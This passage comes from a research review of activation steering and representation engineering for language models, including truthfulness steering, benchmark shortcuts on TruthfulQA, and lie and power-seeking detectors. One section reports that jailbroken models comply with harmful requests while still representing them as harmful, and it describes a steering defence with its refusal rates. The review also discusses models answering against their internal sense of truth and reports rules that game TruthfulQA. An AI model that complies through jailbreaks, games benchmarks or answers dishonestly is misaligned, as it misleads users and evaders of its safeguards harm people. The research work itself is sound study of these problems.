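Pushing along the CCS direction gained 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction. This suggests a slight causal effect, but it isn't a clean test of CCS, because each pair was a true and a false answer to the same question rather than "Yes" and "No" versions of one text, and the researchers used labels to decide which way to push. Pushing along the mean difference, which the paper calls "mass mean shift", gained almost 12 points, and Li and colleagues used it in all their other experiments.

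The probe's direction probably did so much worse because the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best one for changing it. A small example shows how. Take two numbers, a and b, from a head's activation. On average, a is one unit higher for true answers, while b is the same for both. Within each class, a and b have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. The mean difference is then (1, 0). The best linear classifier weights the numbers by

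Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class and the μs are the class averages. This works out as proportional to (1, −0.9). The classifier subtracts most of b from a because that cancels the variation they share, which makes it excellent for reading. But pushing along (1, −0.9) lowers b almost as much as it raises a, although true answers don't have a lower b. The result is a combination that the model rarely meets.

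A later theorem supports using the mean difference. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) explains that Singh and colleagues looked for the smallest linear change that gives one class of texts the same average activation as another, and the solution is to add the mean difference. Their method shifts only the activations of the first class, whereas ITI shifts the activations of all texts.

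The choice of heads mattered too. Shifting all the heads brought the score to only 35.4%. Selecting individual numbers from any head by their probe weights gave the most truthful answers (55.3%) but raised the loss on web text to 4.01.

### How ITI differs from ActAdd

Turner and colleagues describe ITI as a similar method developed independently of ActAdd. ITI needs labelled answers, though Li and colleagues report that 40 samples can be enough. ActAdd needs two prompts and no labels. The labels let ITI users choose which heads to change by measurement, while ActAdd users have to find the layer by trial and error.

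ITI works on selected heads, while ActAdd works on the residual stream at one layer. Since the output of every head is added to the residual stream, ITI in effect also adds vectors to the stream, but at many layers and only in directions that the selected heads can write to. ITI also shifts activations at every token the model generates, while ActAdd changes them only at the opening tokens of the prompt.

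### Later tests of ITI

ITI has not carried over well to newer models. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, reran it as a baseline for their own way of choosing heads, which trains a small autoencoder on each head's activations. Their method also uses mean differences, but pushes harder on the heads it rates as more relevant. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task:

| Model | Unsteered (%) | ITI (%) | Heads chosen by REAL (%) |
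|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on the last two because of grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation. Mean differences worked on the same models with other heads, so the problem seems to be choosing heads by probe accuracy. However, ITI was the baseline to beat here, and more tuning for each model might have improved its results.

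Results on other tasks are mixed. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering attention heads with probe-derived vectors reduced sycophancy more than steering other parts of the layer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found no consistent benefit from steering heads towards correct reasoning, whether the heads were the most promising or chosen at random. One version, which steered 22 heads along probe directions, improved three of 256 outcomes and worsened seven.

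It is also doubtful whether a model has a single truth direction to push along. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task mostly fail on others, and that the directions for different tasks have little in common. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early-layer probes that were nearly perfect on simple facts got negated facts almost exactly backwards, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. ITI chooses heads by how accurate their probes are on their own data, but that accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found truth in general.

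*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. A single probe trained on many kinds of truth and lying did well on all of them. But when the researchers used the general direction to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, it did slight harm. Directions specific to one domain helped on average, raising the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%, but they mostly strengthened answers the model already preferred and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

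### Weaknesses of TruthfulQA

Some of ITI's gains may also reflect flaws in the benchmark. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One rule is to pick the odd one out, since several of the wrong answers often paraphrase each other. The TruthfulQA team responded in *New, improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. Nearly all models did better on the new version than on the old, so the team concluded that the models had not been exploiting the extra options and that past results were probably valid. The odd-one-out rule can't explain ITI's results in any case, because the model doesn't see the answers side by side in either ITI's probing or its multiple-choice scoring.

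The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the right answer from the two options without the question, and it scored 83%. Some of this may reflect knowledge, since a claim like "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is recognizably false without the question. For *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that can't draw on such knowledge, because it uses only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It still identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

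This flaw could affect ITI, because subtracting the average activations for false answers from those for true answers also captures any difference in style. Part of the "truthful" direction may make the model more likely to deny or hedge, which is often the right response on a benchmark of misconceptions. The gain on TriviaQA suggests that the direction contains more than that, since denying or hedging is little help in choosing between two names.

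## What Representation Engineering took over and what it added

Of the three earlier methods, only ITI both reads and changes a property, and Li and colleagues applied it only to truthfulness. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combines reading and control in one framework and applies it to many concepts, including honesty, harmfulness, power-seeking, emotion and social bias.

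Representation Engineering (RepE) follows a view from neuroscience that explains thinking by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. A rival view explains thinking by individual neurons and their connections, and Zou and colleagues compare it to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its neurons and circuits. They call their own approach "top-down" because it starts with a concept, such as honesty, and looks for the activity that accompanies it. They think tracing circuits takes a lot of manual work and can obscure what happens at a higher level.

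Representation Engineering also stated that the population view had no counterpart in machine learning. This is a little ungenerous to CCS, ActAdd and ITI, which all work with directions in activations without explaining the circuits, though the paper does cite all three as earlier work. It added a wider range of concepts, a set of tests for directions, and two stronger methods of control.

### How LAT finds a direction

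RepE finds the direction of a concept with a three-step procedure called Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), a name that alludes to brain scans.

First, the researcher puts each text into a template that mentions the concept. The truthfulness template contains a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For behaviours such as lying, the researcher instead gives a chat model the same statement after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person.

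Next, the researcher records the activation at a chosen token. By default this is the last token of the template, just before the model answers, but it can also be a token from the concept's name, such as "truth" in "truthfulness". For behaviours, LAT uses every token of the response.

Finally, the researcher subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and runs PCA on the differences. The top component is the reading vector, and a new text's score is the dot product of its activation with this vector. Five to 128 pairs are usually enough.

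The last step is close to the principal-component variant of CCS, but the pairs differ. Burns and colleagues paired the "Yes" and "No" versions of one question. LAT can pair two unrelated texts at random, or the honest and dishonest versions of one prompt. With honest and dishonest prompts, the order of subtraction matters. Suppose honesty lies along the first axis, and four honest-minus-dishonest differences are

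(2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1)

Their mean is (2, 0), which points along the honesty axis. But PCA subtracts the mean before it looks for variation. That leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1), so PCA picks the second axis, which has nothing to do with honesty. LAT avoids this by reversing half the subtractions. With the last two reversed, the differences are

(2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1), (−2, 1)

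The mean is now zero, and the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so PCA returns the first axis. A single pair, as in ActAdd, could give (2, 1), which mixes honesty with something else.

CCS doesn't need the reversal because "Yes" is the true answer in some pairs and the false one in others. The truth component therefore already changes sign from pair to pair, and centring removes only the constant difference between the two words. With LAT's honesty prompts, honesty is the constant difference, so centring would remove it without the reversal. The experimenter knows which prompt asked for honesty and could also use the mean difference, which gives the same direction in this example.

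Zou and colleagues also used labelled examples in LAT to decide which end of the vector means "true" and which layer to use, since PCA determines neither. They report that a small share of runs can do much worse than average, because with so few examples the top component sometimes captures a superficial feature of the texts. Label-free probes in the CCS experiments had the same weakness.

### Ways to change a concept

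RepE offers three tools for control. The simplest is the reading vector, which pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the input.

The contrast vector uses the same subtraction as ActAdd, but the procedure repeats it for every input and includes that input in both prompts. To make an answer more truthful, the model processes the user's question once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the two activations is the contrast vector, which can then be added to the activations in the ordinary run. A change at an early layer also affects the later ones, so the procedure works through the chosen layers in order and computes each new vector after making the earlier changes.

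Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) avoids the extra runs by training the model. For each training text, it sets a target

h_target = h + α·c + β·v

where h is the original model's activation, c is the contrast vector, v is an optional reading vector, and α and β set their strengths. Training then adjusts small matrices attached to the attention weights until the model's activations come close to the target. After training, the matrices can merge into the weights, so the model runs at its usual speed. In the TruthfulQA experiment β was zero, which made LoRRA a cheap approximation of the contrast vector.

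There are also three ways to apply a vector v to an activation h:

- addition or subtraction: h′ = h ± v
- conditional addition: h′ = h + sign(h·v)·v
- projection: h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)·v

With v = (1, 0) and two activations, (3, 1) and (−3, 1), addition shifts both in the same direction, to (4, 1) and (−2, 1). Conditional addition moves them to (4, 1) and (−4, 1), which strengthens the tendency each already had. Projection moves both to (0, 1), removing the concept.

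### Testing whether a direction matters

Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of test for a direction. A correlation test measures how well the direction predicts the concept in new texts. A manipulation test strengthens or weakens the activity along the direction and checks whether the output changes. A termination test removes that activity and measures how much performance falls, which shows whether the activity is necessary. A recovery test removes the concept completely, restores only the activity along the direction, and measures how much performance returns. Most of the paper's experiments are correlation and manipulation tests.

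One of the better-controlled experiments tried to reduce a model's recitation of memorised text. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a memorisation vector, derived from the openings of well-known books, lowered this to 37.9%. Subtracting a vector with the same numbers in shuffled order lowered it only to 87.4%. The model's accuracy at dating historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the memorisation vector had not simply damaged its knowledge.

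Representation Engineering compared five ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, using every test except recovery. Logistic regression, an ordinary probe trained with labels, read utility most accurately but had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The difference between "Love" and "Hate", ActAdd's own example, did well at reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA and k-means clustering, which don't need labels, had a clear effect in all three tests. The mean difference, which needs labels, did best overall.

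This agrees with ITI's comparison of directions, where the mean difference also steered much better than probe weights. A 2024 paper by Wattenberg and Viégas calls this gap between probing and steering the "predict/control discrepancy", according to a comment on *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*. The steering part of the utility test was rather loose, however, because a sentiment classifier judged the outputs, and a vector that merely made the text more cheerful would have passed.

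### Comparisons with the earlier methods

The paper's best-known result is on MC1, the multiple-choice task of TruthfulQA. The table gives accuracy for two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat:

| Method | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of ActAdd | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Zou and colleagues report that the contrast vector scored 18.1 points higher than the unchanged 13B model, but it requires more than three times the computation for each answer. Their ActAdd variant takes the difference between the last-token activations of two prompts, which they found worked better than the original method. The reading vector beat this variant by only 0.4 points on the smaller model and 3.6 on the larger one. So PCA over many examples contributed little here, and most of the contrast vector's gain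 came from recomputing a difference between two prompts for every input. LoRRA's gain of 11.6 points is smaller but may be more useful, since it adds almost no computation after training.

The table has no row for ITI. According to Zou, as relayed by another researcher in an online discussion, this was because ITI uses labels and trains on TruthfulQA questions, whereas the benchmark is meant for models with no prior exposure to its questions. Zou added that the team had tried the published Llama 2 model with ITI built in, and that it did worse than their methods. The objection is reasonable, but training ITI on questions from another benchmark would have met it. The contrast vector would probably still have scored higher, since ITI gained only about four points on the 7B chat model in the rerun by Zhan and colleagues, which used a different set-up.

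Reading gave higher scores than control. When LAT picked the answer with the highest truthfulness score, the 70B model reached 65.9 to 69.8%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The standard method, which picks the answer the model finds most probable, gave 29.9%. Zou and colleagues attribute much of this gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that contradict its internal concept of truth. But when they simply asked the 70B model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale, it reached 59.2%. Asking thus closed nearly three quarters of the gap without any access to activations. The most probable answer is often the most familiar one, and a model that ranks it first is not necessarily lying. The case for LAT is stronger for the 7B model, where asking gave 32.2% and LAT at least 55.0%.

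LAT also did better than CCS on six datasets with the DeBERTa model, averaging 82% against 69%. The largest gain was on COPA, which tests cause and effect, from 61% to 90%. These figures compare the whole methods, because LAT used new prompts and read the activation at the concept's name, while the CCS figures came from the original paper. PCA is unlikely to explain the difference, since in the experiments by Burns and colleagues the principal-component variant scored 77.0% on DeBERTa across ten datasets, slightly below the 78.5% of CCS. The template probably helped more, since leaving it out greatly reduced LAT's accuracy on utility.

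The choice of token can matter just as much. In one experiment, the prompt included a user's random guess about how truthful an answer was. With the 13B model, LAT's TruthfulQA accuracy at the last token fell from 49.7% to 37.8%, about as large a drop as when the model rated the answers itself. At the token "truth", accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 56.2%.

### An early defence against jailbreaks

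Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues tested whether they work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. They derived a harmfulness vector for the chat model Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions. The vector distinguished harmful from benign instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when the instructions came with a jailbreak. The model evidently still represented the harmful requests as harmful when it complied with them.

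That suggested a defence. Adding the harmfulness vector to every input might make the model refuse harmless requests as well, so the researchers used conditional addition. They tested it on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful:

| | No jailbreak | Manual jailbreak | Automatic jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests refused (%)** | | | |
| Unchanged | 99 | 65 | 16 |
| Plain addition | 99 | 78 | 81 |
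| Conditional addition | 99 | 84 | 83 |
| **Benign requests followed (%)** | | | |
| Unchanged | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Plain addition | 86 | 95 | 92 |
| Conditional addition | 88 | 96 | 92 |

Against the automatic jailbreak, refusals rose from 16% to 83%, a large effect for a single vector per layer. Conditional addition did only slightly better than plain addition. It also reduced compliance with benign requests from 94% to 88% when there was no jailbreak, as is the case for nearly all real requests. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed to get around it.

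LoRRA changed behaviour less in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores players' conduct. Training the 13B model away from power-seeking and immorality lowered its power score from 105.4 to 99.9 and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, with no loss of game reward. Training it in the opposite direction hardly changed either score.

### The dispute over novelty

After the blogger Scott Alexander wrote enthusiastically about RepE, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that the paper showed little value beyond linear probes, which were already well known. For reading, the obvious baseline is a probe trained with labels, which did at least as well as LAT in the utility test. For control, the baseline should be ordinary fine-tuning, which is missing from the TruthfulQA comparison. In AxBench's later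 comparisons of this kind, prompting and fine-tuning both steered better than LAT's directions.

Greenblatt also doubted that "unsupervised" meant much in practice. PCA finds the right concept only if the examples differ mainly in that concept, so someone has to build a dataset where they do. In the harmfulness experiment, for example, the researchers paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one to get a stronger signal, which they could do only because they knew which was which. Pairing unlabelled texts at random requires less knowledge, but someone still has to choose texts that vary mainly in the intended concept.

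It is also unclear what a reading vector detects. An honesty vector may respond to lies in a text rather than to the model being about to lie. Some of the paper's own examples are consistent with this. Its lie detector responded when the model only discussed the consequences of lying, and its immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless output.

Replying to a similar objection, Zou said that equating LAT with regular probing "might be an oversimplification". Ordinary probes often generalise poorly and fail at control, and Zou credited LAT's success to the design of the task and the choice of where to read the activations. The results with templates and tokens support Zou's point about design. They don't answer Greenblatt's main point, because they don't show that a labelled probe with the same template and token would do worse at reading.

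Greenblatt thought the Representation Engineering paper presented a useful framework, combined reading and control so that each could check the other, and showed in more cases than CCS had that labels aren't always necessary. Greenblatt also expected the method to need fewer examples than earlier ways of controlling a model, and thought simple classifiers on activations could plausibly catch bad behaviour that other methods miss.

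### What grew out of RepE

LoRRA's idea of training a model towards chosen activations led to some of the later defences, of which circuit breakers (Zou and others, 2024) are the best known. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) places them among methods that fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful material come close to random noise. These methods aim to destroy the representation a harmful answer would need, rather than move activations towards a concept as LoRRA does, and they work without a vector for harmfulness. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), describes circuit breakers as particularly effective.

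Later work also built on the other operations. In several methods, whether or how strongly to steer now depends on the input, often on how closely its activations match the steering vector. Yu and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that represents refusal while training the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, which should force it to represent refusal in more than one way.

The name RepE now also covers methods that came before it. Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers and define RepE as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour. They count ActAdd and ITI as early examples. CCS doesn't control behaviour, so they include it only as a way of finding a direction. Bartoszcze and colleagues write that RepE, ActAdd, ITI and contrastive activation addition share a framework "developed in parallel". That is roughly right for ActAdd and ITI, but the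 RepE paper came later, cited both and used a version of ActAdd as a baseline. The same survey also wrongly says that CCS uses supervised learning on labelled data, when CCS was designed to work without labels.

Later work has favoured the mean difference over RepE's default method for finding a direction. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of calculating one from two sets of activations, and the mean difference did best in six. Probe weights usually came next, while PCA and CCS tended to do worse. Contrary to AxBench, Wehner and colleagues also conclude that RepE methods tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, though they warn that unbiased comparisons are scarce, even between RepE methods.
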